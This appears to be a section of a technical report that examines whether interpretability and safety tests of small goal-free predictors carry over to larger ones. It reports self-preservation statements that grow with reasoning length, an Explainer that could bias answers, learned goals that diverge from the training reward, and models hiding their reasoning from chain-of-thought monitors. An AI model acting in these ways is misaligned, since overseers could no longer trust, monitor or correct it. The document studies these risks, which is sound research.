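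A network can also build a mechanism gradually and start relying on it suddenly. This happens in grokking, for instance when a small network learns addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones for a long time. Meanwhile, a general method slowly forms inside it, but the memorised answers still dominate the output. Once the general method dominates instead, accuracy on new sums rises sharply. The stored rhyme in Gemma looks similar. The probe's signal grew fairly steadily with model size, from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B, but only the largest model used the stored rhyme.

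The most worrying jump for the argument from small predictors to large ones is a sudden change in how a network uses what it represents. An accurate predictor of human affairs will have to represent people's plans, the effects of announcements and perhaps its own developers, so a check for these representations will find them in every large predictor, whether or not it has a goal. Researchers would also need to test how the predictor uses them, and repeat that test at each new size, because a clean result at one size is little evidence about the next.

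The argument that jumps are artefacts of scoring is less reassuring about goals than about arithmetic. A tester can give partial credit in arithmetic because the right answer is known, but to detect a slight lean towards an outcome, the tester must first decide which outcome to test for. A goal could also develop gradually. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that nobody explicitly trained, even if they appear gradually.

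### How much warning internal study gives

If a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, monitoring the mechanism could give early warning of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe several examples besides grokking. Models that fill in missing words developed attention patterns that follow sentence structure before their scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in the model's factual knowledge, which then improved rapidly.

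They warn that nearly all this evidence is retrospective. Researchers analysed a finished mechanism, worked out how to measure it, and then looked for it in saved versions from earlier in training. A laboratory that wants advance warning has to know what to measure before the finished mechanism exists. Hanna and Ameisen's method comes closer, since a tester can look for a feature that represents "accountant" in a small model without having seen a large one. But Hanna and Ameisen knew which word the model should be planning for, and nobody knows in advance which outcome a hidden goal would concern.

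Snell and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how far this threshold moved as the amount of fine-tuning data changed. Using only small models, they could then predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That range is useful but short. If a laboratory's large predictor used a million times the training computation of its small ones, the laboratory would need about ten such forecasts in a row, with new measurements at each step.

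A laboratory could adapt the method to goals by training predictors of several sizes to steer towards a chosen outcome and recording how much training each needs. If a 1B predictor needed 10,000 examples and a 10B predictor needed 100, an accidental signal too weak to affect the small one might be enough for the large one. The experiment would show how the amount of training needed changes with size, but not that any predictor had acquired a goal by itself.

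### Planning without a goal

Taken literally, premise 3 is false for language models. Planning could carry a goal, and the Qwen-3 models went from hardly any planning for the word "an" at 0.6B parameters to reliable planning at 14B. No one seems to have run the same tests on a network trained to match a posterior. But Leela's policy learned to look ahead when trained to match a calculation, so there is little reason to think an inference network couldn't. The argument from small to large therefore needs the narrower premise that if a large predictor plans, it does so only to find the correct answer.

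The planning in these studies is compatible with that. The "accountant" features promote "an" because "an" comes before "accountant" in English, so the plan makes the prediction more accurate. Leela's search looks for winning moves, and the policy predicts which move the search will favour. Someone who plays the policy's top move every turn creates a chess-playing agent, but that depends on how they use the predictions.

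Researchers could test the narrower premise in an artificial world. Suppose a predictor estimates the chance of rain, and a reservoir manager releases water when the estimate is high. The manager's decision doesn't affect the rain, so the correct estimate is the same whether or not the manager will see it. If the predictor gives higher estimates when the manager will see them, it is making an error, though the cause could just be a distraction. The researchers could then reverse the manager's rule, so that a high estimate leads to holding water back. If the error also reverses, the estimates depend on how they would affect the reservoir's level, as they would if the predictor had a goal.

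If such a lean appeared, the researchers could switch off the planning features and see whether it disappeared. Running the whole test on predictors smaller and larger than the size at which planning appears would show whether planning changes which answers the predictor gives, or only how well it predicts.

### Whether preferences become more coherent with size

A goal requires a consistent ranking of outcomes and a means of pursuing them. There is some evidence that language models develop such rankings as they grow. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They then counted cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter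 of all triples. The largest models produced one in less than 1%.

They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. It gives each outcome x a bell curve of utilities with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such a function described its choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI systems acquire value systems as they grow.

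One objection is that a model can state a preference without having to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles when choosing which question to answer. The result was weaker for work tasks. Some models strongly tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position, and when the researchers excluded these models, the correlation between capability and cycles was only −0.25 and could have been chance. More capable models also showed a stronger tendency to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, which is hard to explain as something their developers wanted.

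In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute that coherence grows with size. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same alternatives. A coherent chooser should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-version series met this standard. In the GPT-5.4 family, the figures were 25% for the smallest model, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest. Letting the models reason before answering raised all three, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it.

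The test fails a whole series for one small dip, but it passes a model that picks the same side every time, even if the model ignores the differences between versions. Better versions generally won more often, so the models' choices were far from random. Size comparisons within a family are also hard to interpret, because companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. The results are evidence against a simple rise in coherence with size, but they don't show that the preferences are absent.

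It matters more for safety whether such rankings affect anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings, then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the model to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could adjust their effort and the judges could detect the difference. The models may not have taken the sponsor's promise seriously, but they wrote worse entries when the sponsor's cause was harmful. A consistent ranking in one setting is therefore weak evidence of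 a goal that carries over to others.

Nearly all these models are assistants, trained to follow instructions and respond in a certain character. None was trained as a predictor that seeks a posterior. The nearest case is the base version of GLM-4.5, which has learned only to continue text. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, 10.1% of the base model's series were in order, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. This suggests that much of the coherence comes from later training, although they scored the base model by a different method and the test gives low scores to any model that is often undecided. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, so they couldn't tell where the preferences they found came from.

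A predictor like the Scientist AI would need a different test. If someone asks it how a person with consistent preferences will choose, its answers should be consistent too. Evidence that the predictor has its own preferences would therefore have to come from its errors. Researchers could fit a utility function to the errors of predictors of several sizes, in artificial worlds where they know the correct answers and where each answer affects some later event. If the errors of small predictors favoured unrelated outcomes and those of larger ones increasingly favoured the same few, that would be evidence against even the narrower version of premise 3.

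## More computation at the time of answering

The Qwen-3 models gained planning abilities as they got larger. A network can also gain abilities without changing its weights if its developers let it compute for longer before it answers. A predictor that answers in a single pass is the easiest kind to check, but its users will often want the better answers that come from many passes.

### What one pass can compute

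Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. In a network with 100 layers, the longest chain of operations where each depends on the one before is about 100 layers long, however long the question is.

Suppose a coin is under one of five cups in a row, and the cups are swapped according to a list. Finding where the coin ends up by following the swaps in order takes one step per swap. It is faster to merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while a transformer's number of layers stays the same. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) discusses the general version of this problem,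 combining rearrangements of five objects, which most theorists believe is too hard for a transformer that answers immediately.

The problem becomes easy if the network writes down the coin's position after each swap, since each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. Such written steps are called a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from them, depending on how their number grows with the length of the input, n:

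| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what circuits of a fixed depth can compute |
| About log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About n | 1,000 | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About n² | 1 million | Also whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | – | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

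Their proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine. The tape doesn't fit inside the network, so the network reconstructs the part it needs from its own text. It adds up the machine's earlier movements to find where the machine is now, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

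The limits on a single pass depend on conjectures. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists as an open problem whether fixed-depth circuits of this kind are weaker than polynomial-time computers. The results also concern inputs that grow without limit, so a tester can't use them to work out how many swaps a particular network can follow. They describe what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting.

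The theory is still relevant to planning. A network can consider many alternatives in parallel, but it has to follow each one move by move, because the position after the fifth move depends on the fourth. A single pass therefore limits how far ahead a network can plan more than how many plans it can consider. If a 100-layer network writes 10,000 tokens before answering, its longest chain of operations could be a million layers long, compared with 100 in a single pass.

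A tester who has checked all 196,830 one-pass answers of a ten-variable predictor against the correct ones can rule out steering in those answers. This is only indirect evidence about the same predictor when it uses 10,000 tokens of reasoning, because the longer computation may do things that no single pass can, even with the same weights.

### A network that plans further when it has more time

It is easier to see how a trained network uses extra steps when the network is small enough to analyse in detail. In the puzzle Sokoban, a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million parameters in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The network learned the game by reinforcement learning, so it isn't an example of a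 goal-free system, but its planning mechanism is unusually well understood. It runs three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move.

A probe could read planned box movements from this state up to 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy. Rewriting the plan at a box's square redirected the box in up to 82.5% of cases.

The network was given extra time by being shown the same board repeatedly without its moves being carried out. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%, and its plan became longer and more accurate with each step. In levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have that time. More than 16 thinking steps made its performance slightly worse.

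The network had also learned a way to get extra thinking time that nobody designed. Early in some levels, the worker walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces the network's reward. The plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games, and giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Limiting the computation per move therefore doesn't limit the computation that goes into a plan. The Scientist AI's predictor keeps no state between questions, so it can't gain time in this way, but it could do something similar if a scaffold let it request more explanations.

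Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out how the network builds a plan. Its internal state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. In a channel for rightward pushes, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The plan grows as follows:

1. Small filters mark the squares next to each box and each target.
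2. Other filters copy each mark to the neighbouring square, so a path grows forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The filters for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. The same filters carry these back along the path, which erases the dead end and lets another branch grow.
4. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

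Each application of a filter extends the path by one square, so longer plans need more steps. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and the researchers adapted its output stage so that it could play on larger ones. It solved simple zigzag corridors on every board up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. The marks weakened as the path grew, and on a 40 × 40 board the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares.

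Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the internal state by 1.2 fixed this, and the network could solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 and also the 40 × 40 level. The study's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan for the 40 × 40 level looping at 1.4. On much larger boards the plans faded again, and larger factors made the network's internal values chaotic.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a small adjustment matters. If each extension keeps 80% of a mark's strength, 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares and 20% after 40, but only 4% after 80. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 112%, so the marks grow with distance and can overwhelm everything else. The real network is more complicated, but it fits this pattern.

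The network already had a mechanism for longer plans, and changing some of the weights by 20% was enough to make it work. A tester who used only the original weights could have concluded, correctly for that network, that its plans never reach beyond 15 squares, even with extra time. But further training could easily change the weights by that much. How far a mechanism reaches in a small test is therefore weak evidence of how far it reaches elsewhere, unless the tester knows what limits it. The researchers found the limit here by looking inside the network, and the thinking steps alone would not have revealed it.

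Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this network is a real example of a mesa-optimiser, and that its learned values differ from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every move, so shorter paths score higher, but the path channels contain no measure of length. Shorter paths normally win because they connect the box to the target sooner. When the researchers tested this by planting two unfinished paths that each lacked two squares, the network chose the one with 13 squares over the one with 7. Its usual preference for short paths came from the order in which the computation ran, so a tester would not have found it by searching the individual components.

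### From single calls to a whole procedure

The same problem could arise in the Scientist AI, which can call the predictor many times for one answer. The system can answer in a single pass or average over several sets of statements from the Explainer, each of which may form a chain. Bengio and colleagues compare the first mode to fast intuition and the second to slow, verbal reasoning.

Whether the whole procedure is goal-free if each call is goal-free depends on how accurate the calls are. With exact answers, the Explainer could not influence the result at all. For any question y, context x and intermediate statement z, the rules of probability give

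P(y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) + P(not z | x) × P(y | x, not z).

The left side does not contain z. An engineer calculating the chance that a bridge fails this year will get the same answer by considering floods as by considering corrosion, as long as every probability is right.

Real estimates contain errors, and the Explainer's choice of statements determines which errors enter the answer. Suppose the true probability of some harm is 10%, and the estimates from a hundred possible statements scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Averaging all of them gives about 10%. An Explainer that always proposed the statement with the lowest resulting estimate would give about 5%, even though each call would still produce an unbiased, only slightly inaccurate estimate.

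An Explainer could learn to do this if its training rewarded proposals that led to released answers or satisfied users. The rule against training on consequences therefore has to apply to the Explainer as strictly as to the predictor.

Small errors can also compound along a chain. If a harm requires 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of happening given the ones before, its probability is 12.2%. If the predictor puts each step at 88.2% instead, every estimate is within two percentage points of the correct value, but the result is 8.1%, which is a third too low.

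Bengio and colleagues argue that a chain of this kind can't be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion "for free", because training penalises each wrong probability. The arithmetic partly supports them. Under the standard logarithmic loss, the 20 small errors add a total penalty of 0.033, about three times the 0.010 for stating 8.1% directly. But each small error adds only 0.0016, so it would be harder to notice than a single large error, and training might not remove it if the predictor makes many other errors of that size.

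In the formal argument, Q denotes the full prediction, including any averaging with the Explainer. The bound on dangerous predictors therefore applies to the whole procedure, which avoids the logical gap in inferring its safety from the safety of single calls. But the quantities in the bound must then be small for the procedure that people actually use. If training used only short explanations, nobody would know the loss of the version with long ones, or how many predictors with a similar loss are dangerous.

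The way the procedure combines its calls can also make it an agent, just as always playing a chess network's top move turns its predictions into an agent. The Explainer avoids this as long as it weighs statements by how likely they are to be true and not by the consequences of the answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent even if the predictor is not, and leave the safety of such systems to other work.

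Researchers could test much of this on ten-variable predictors. They could attach an Explainer, let it propose one, ten, a hundred and then a thousand sets of statements, and compare every answer with the correct one each time. If the errors shrank towards zero, extra computation would make the procedure safer as well as more accurate. If the errors settled into a consistent bias, researchers could replace the Explainer with a random choice of statements to see whether the bias came from the Explainer or the predictor.

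A related test would work on predictors of any size, because it doesn't require correct answers. A tester could ask the predictor the same question through many different sets of intermediate statements. By the formula above, all the results should agree, so the spread between them shows how much an Explainer could influence the answer. A small spread would limit the harm that a badly trained Explainer could do, but it would not rule out an error that all the results share.

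### What longer reasoning does to current models

No one appears to have published such tests on a Scientist AI, so the evidence comes from language models. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the model has to count two pieces of fruit in a question that also contains irrelevant probabilities. With more reasoning, Claude models were increasingly distracted by the irrelevant details, while OpenAI's o-series models tended to fixate on problems that looked familiar. In a task about predicting students' grades, some models shifted from sensible starting assumptions to misleading correlations when they reasoned for longer.

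The same researchers also asked models about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, so a tester who allowed only short answers would have underestimated this tendency. This finding is weak evidence of a goal, since what a model says about its preferences often has little effect on its other work. But it shows that the amount of reasoning can change the result of a safety test even when the model's weights stay the same.

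Longer reasoning might also make errors less like the pursuit of a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into bias, which repeats when the model answers the same question again, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is 50%, the error of a predictor that always answers 40% is all bias, while the error of one that alternates between 40% and 60% is all variance, though their average squared errors are the same. The researchers define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance.

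On all the tasks and frontier models the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several of them larger models were more incoherent. They expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is encouraging, since a predictor that steered towards an outcome should be biased in a particular direction. But incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the bias gets worse. If the squared bias doubles from 10 to 20 while the variance grows from 10 to 80, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

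Averaging matters even more for the Scientist AI. Averaging 100 independent attempts cuts the variance to a hundredth of its single-attempt value but leaves the bias unchanged. In the example just given, the variance would fall from 80 to 0.8 and the squared bias would stay at 20, so bias would account for 96% of the remaining error, up from 20%. The averaged answer would be much more accurate, but its remaining error would also be much more consistent. A tester who had found only scattered errors in single attempts could have missed this bias, so the averaged answers need their own test.

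### Reasoning that nobody can read

Written reasoning has a major safety advantage in an ordinary transformer, where any chain of operations longer than the stack of layers has to pass through the text. Someone who reads the text therefore sees at least a trace of every long computation. The text may still mislead the reader, and it reveals little about the computation within each forward pass.

That hidden part seems to be growing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models can solve increasingly hard problems with no visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models'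 ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data.

If this pattern also holds for predictors, network size and test-time computation are not fully separate risks. A larger predictor would do more reasoning in each pass, even with the same number of written steps. A safety case that limited only the written steps would allow more computation as the network grew.

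The Explainer's statements give the Scientist AI some protection, but the predictor judges each one in a pass whose workings are hidden. A powerful network might work out an answer almost entirely within these passes, with the ten written statements contributing little. A tester could check for this by making the predictor treat one statement as false. If an answer that supposedly depends on that statement hardly changes, the reasoning did not happen in the written explanation.

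Developers could also choose an architecture that does long computations without writing text, which would leave an auditor with no text to read. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. According to the results it reviews, these networks can perform any deterministic computation that written steps allow, using as many iterations as there would be steps. When the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they can do strictly more than the same number of written steps allows.

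The Sokoban network is similar in that its thinking steps produce no text. Taufeeque and colleagues could still follow its plans square by square by reading its internal channels directly. But they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, even though the network has only 1.29 million parameters.

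## How much of a larger network can be explained

Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret 75 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels, or 78%. That figure is a simple measure of interpretability coverage, the share of a network's computation that an explanation accounts for. A predictor with the same coverage could still have a goal in the uninterpreted 22%.

Any such percentage depends on what the researchers count. There are at least four options:

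| Measure | How a tester obtains it | What a high score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Rebuild the network's internal activity from the explanation, and see how much of the variation the copy reproduces | Activity that is faint or rare but important |
| Performance kept | Put the rebuilt activity back into the network, and see how much of its accuracy survives | Computation that seldom affects ordinary answers |
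| Prompts with a usable circuit | Draw prompts at random, and count how often a small set of components reproduces the answer | Computation outside those components, and prompts that nobody drew |
| Length of a proof | Use the explanation to prove a minimum level of performance, and compare the work with checking every input | Behaviour on the inputs where the proof still allows mistakes |

### Sparse autoencoders

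Most work on variance explained and performance kept uses sparse autoencoders. They address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible activity, with most directions nearly at right angles to each other. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover these directions. (The transcoders that revealed planning features in Qwen-3 are a close relative.) It works as follows:

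1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activity at one layer. For each token, this is a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i).
3. A decoder rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum, x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i, where d_i is the direction for feature i.
4. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping most features at zero. It either penalises active features or keeps only the k strongest.
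5. Researchers label a feature by reading the text that activates it most. They can test the label by strengthening the feature and watching what the model writes.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, one of which responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance at the layer studied.

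Adding features to an autoencoder brought diminishing returns. Over a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the features in a million-feature autoencoder never activated, compared with 65% in the largest one. Rarer concepts also required larger autoencoders to find, so a goal that affected only a few unusual answers would probably be among the last things this method found.

Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking, but they caution that a model can represent lying without lying itself. An accurate predictor of human affairs would have to represent it.

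### A score of 98% and a score of 10%

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. When they replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's copy, GPT-4 kept 98.2% of its performance by one measure, but by another it became only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation.

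Both can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4's loss is normally 2.00, rises to 12.00 if researchers set the layer's activity to zero, and is 2.18 if they substitute the autoencoder's copy. Zeroing the layer adds 10.00 points of loss and the copy adds only 0.18, so the copy recovers 98.2% of the difference. But language models improve slowly as developers add computation, so getting from 2.18 to 2.00 might take ten times as much training. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training computation, because zeroing a layer does so much damage that even a poor explanation scores well against it.

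The 10% figure is also more relevant to extrapolation. The explanation loses about as much performance as the last tenfold increase in training gained, so it may leave out much of what distinguishes a large network from a smaller one, and could easily miss anything new that appeared between the two sizes.

### What more features can and cannot explain

Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law for autoencoders trained on GPT-4. With n features, of which k are active on each token, the unexplained share of the variance is

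exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as n grows, and the second does not depend on n at all. The last two rows of this table extend the formula beyond the largest autoencoder they trained:

| Features | Unexplained with 32 active | Unexplained with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
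| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

Allowing more active features increases the variance explained, but each explanation then has more parts for a person to understand. Variance explained can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder could reach a perfect score by giving every pattern of activity its own feature, which would explain nothing. The labels given to features may also be wrong. In one case they cite, a feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automatic grader gave a high score to the label "stop".

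Larger models are harder to explain with autoencoders. With k fixed, Gao and colleagues needed more features to reach the same error in a larger model of the GPT-4 family, and the error fell more slowly as they added features. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Autoencoders with about 32,000 features explained 79.6% of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B but 74.3% in Qwen3-8B.

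Koriagin and colleagues mainly studied how much data an autoencoder needs. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different activations (records of the model's activity on one token). For an autoencoder with 32,000 features on Llama-3.1 8B, repeating 40 million activations 32 times worked almost as well as using 1.28 billion different ones. Doubling the number of features roughly doubled the number of different activations needed. Larger autoencoders still explained more, from 65% with 16,000 features to 72% with 128,000, and the fitted ceiling was 76%.

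This lets autoencoders be trained with fewer resources, but it could cause a search for goals to miss rare features. If a feature occurs independently on a share p of tokens, the chance that it is missing from U stored activations is (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would be missing from 40 million activations 96% of the time. Repeating the data could not add the feature, and its absence would hardly change the variance explained.

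### The part that stays unexplained

The constant term in the scaling law could come from features too rare for any autoencoder to have learned yet, or from activity that isn't made of sparse features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by studying the autoencoders' errors in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They split each error into the part that a linear function of the original activity could predict and the remainder.

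The predictable part was about half of the error, though the share varied a lot between autoencoders. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew by several orders of magnitude, provided the number of active features stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the unpredictable part, they were less accurate and their features were harder to interpret. So the unpredictable part probably contains fewer ordinary features that a larger autoencoder could find.

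Removing the unexplained part of the model's activity raised the loss in proportion to that part's size, so it isn't harmless noise. Engels and colleagues reduced the unexplained part somewhat by using what autoencoders had found at earlier layers, but a better search for the feature strengths barely helped.

They also found that large autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. A tester can therefore predict, before training a larger autoencoder, which tokens it will do badly on. But training a larger one will not do much to uncover a mechanism that operates mainly on those tokens.

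### Proofs that assume the worst

Variance explained and performance kept are averages, so a small unexplained part of the network has little effect on them, whatever it does. A proof of the network's performance has to assume the worst about that part. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried such proofs on a tiny transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starts, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

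Running a network on all 64^4 (16.8 million) inputs proves its accuracy exactly. Understanding the network allows a shorter proof. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix those numbers, so nobody has to check the mixtures. In this table, v is the number of possible tokens, k is the number of tokens the network reads, and d is its width:

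| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | v^(k+1) × k × d |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | v^3 × k^2 |
| The explanation of attention and copying | 2^21 | 70.2% | v^2 × k^2 + v^2 × d |

Doubling the number of possible tokens multiplies the work by 32 for the exhaustive proof, 8 for the middle one and 4 for the shortest. Lengthening the input from four numbers to five multiplies the work by 80 for the exhaustive proof and by less than 1.6 for the other two. With 100,000 possible tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens, the exhaustive proof would take more than 10^5,000 operations. The middle proof would take about 10^21, which is fewer than it takes to train a modest language model.

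These formulas apply only to a network consisting of a single attention layer. In deeper networks, small approximation errors would pass through many layers. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case must allow for 100, and the gap widens when layers multiply errors together. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their tiny network. When they simplified four of its matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They left larger models to future work.

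*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods. According to the paper, more accurate explanations allow tighter guarantees and simpler ones allow shorter proofs. This grade can differ greatly from how much performance a network keeps when researchers delete the components that an explanation treats as unimportant. When Gross and colleagues deleted one such component, the part of attention that depends on a number's position, average accuracy did not fall. Yet the shortest proof in the table guarantees only 70% accuracy.

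A guarantee is useful in a search for goals because it holds whatever the unexplained part of the network does. But a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows mistakes on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so a network could steer on rare inputs and still meet it. A proof also requires a property that can be defined mathematically. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but a proof about a large predictor would need the correct probabilities or a precise definition of steering.

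### Do circuits survive as networks grow?

A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task when researchers disrupt the rest. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance with at most 5% of its connections.

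One of their four tasks is to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody. The correct answer is "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce the attention on that name, and others copy the remaining name. Tigges and colleagues found this procedure in every size from 160 million parameters up, with small differences. Heads sometimes dropped out of the circuit during training and others replaced them, but the procedure stayed the same. A tester should therefore look for a function rather than a component in a fixed place, as Trott also found.

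Larger models did tend to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components in the circuit on the four tasks. Knowing the procedure in a small model helps with a larger one, but the larger one has more components to trace. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do, so their results don't cover mechanisms that only large models have. They think it quite possible that harder tasks would show different trends.

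Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that a network's design affects the difficulty more than its size does. He compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and counted how many attention heads he had to disable to destroy 80% of a model's performance on a task:

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
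| Continuing a repeated sequence | no working circuit, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all three models know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. Many leading models use something similar, so they may be easier to study than one would expect from their size. However, the two families also differ in their training data and methods, and he says only a matched experiment could separate these causes. His text and table are also inconsistent about whether the smallest Qwen2.5 needs eight disabled heads or one for factual recall.

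A low count may also be a poor guide to how well anyone understands the task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for names and facts was in the first layer, which every later layer depends on. Disabling that head could therefore stop the model from doing the task without showing how the model does it. Venkatesh's controls, in which disabling other heads did no damage, show that the head is necessary, but most of the computation could still happen elsewhere. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the critical heads were in later layers, so someone who had studied only that model would have looked in the wrong layers of the larger ones.

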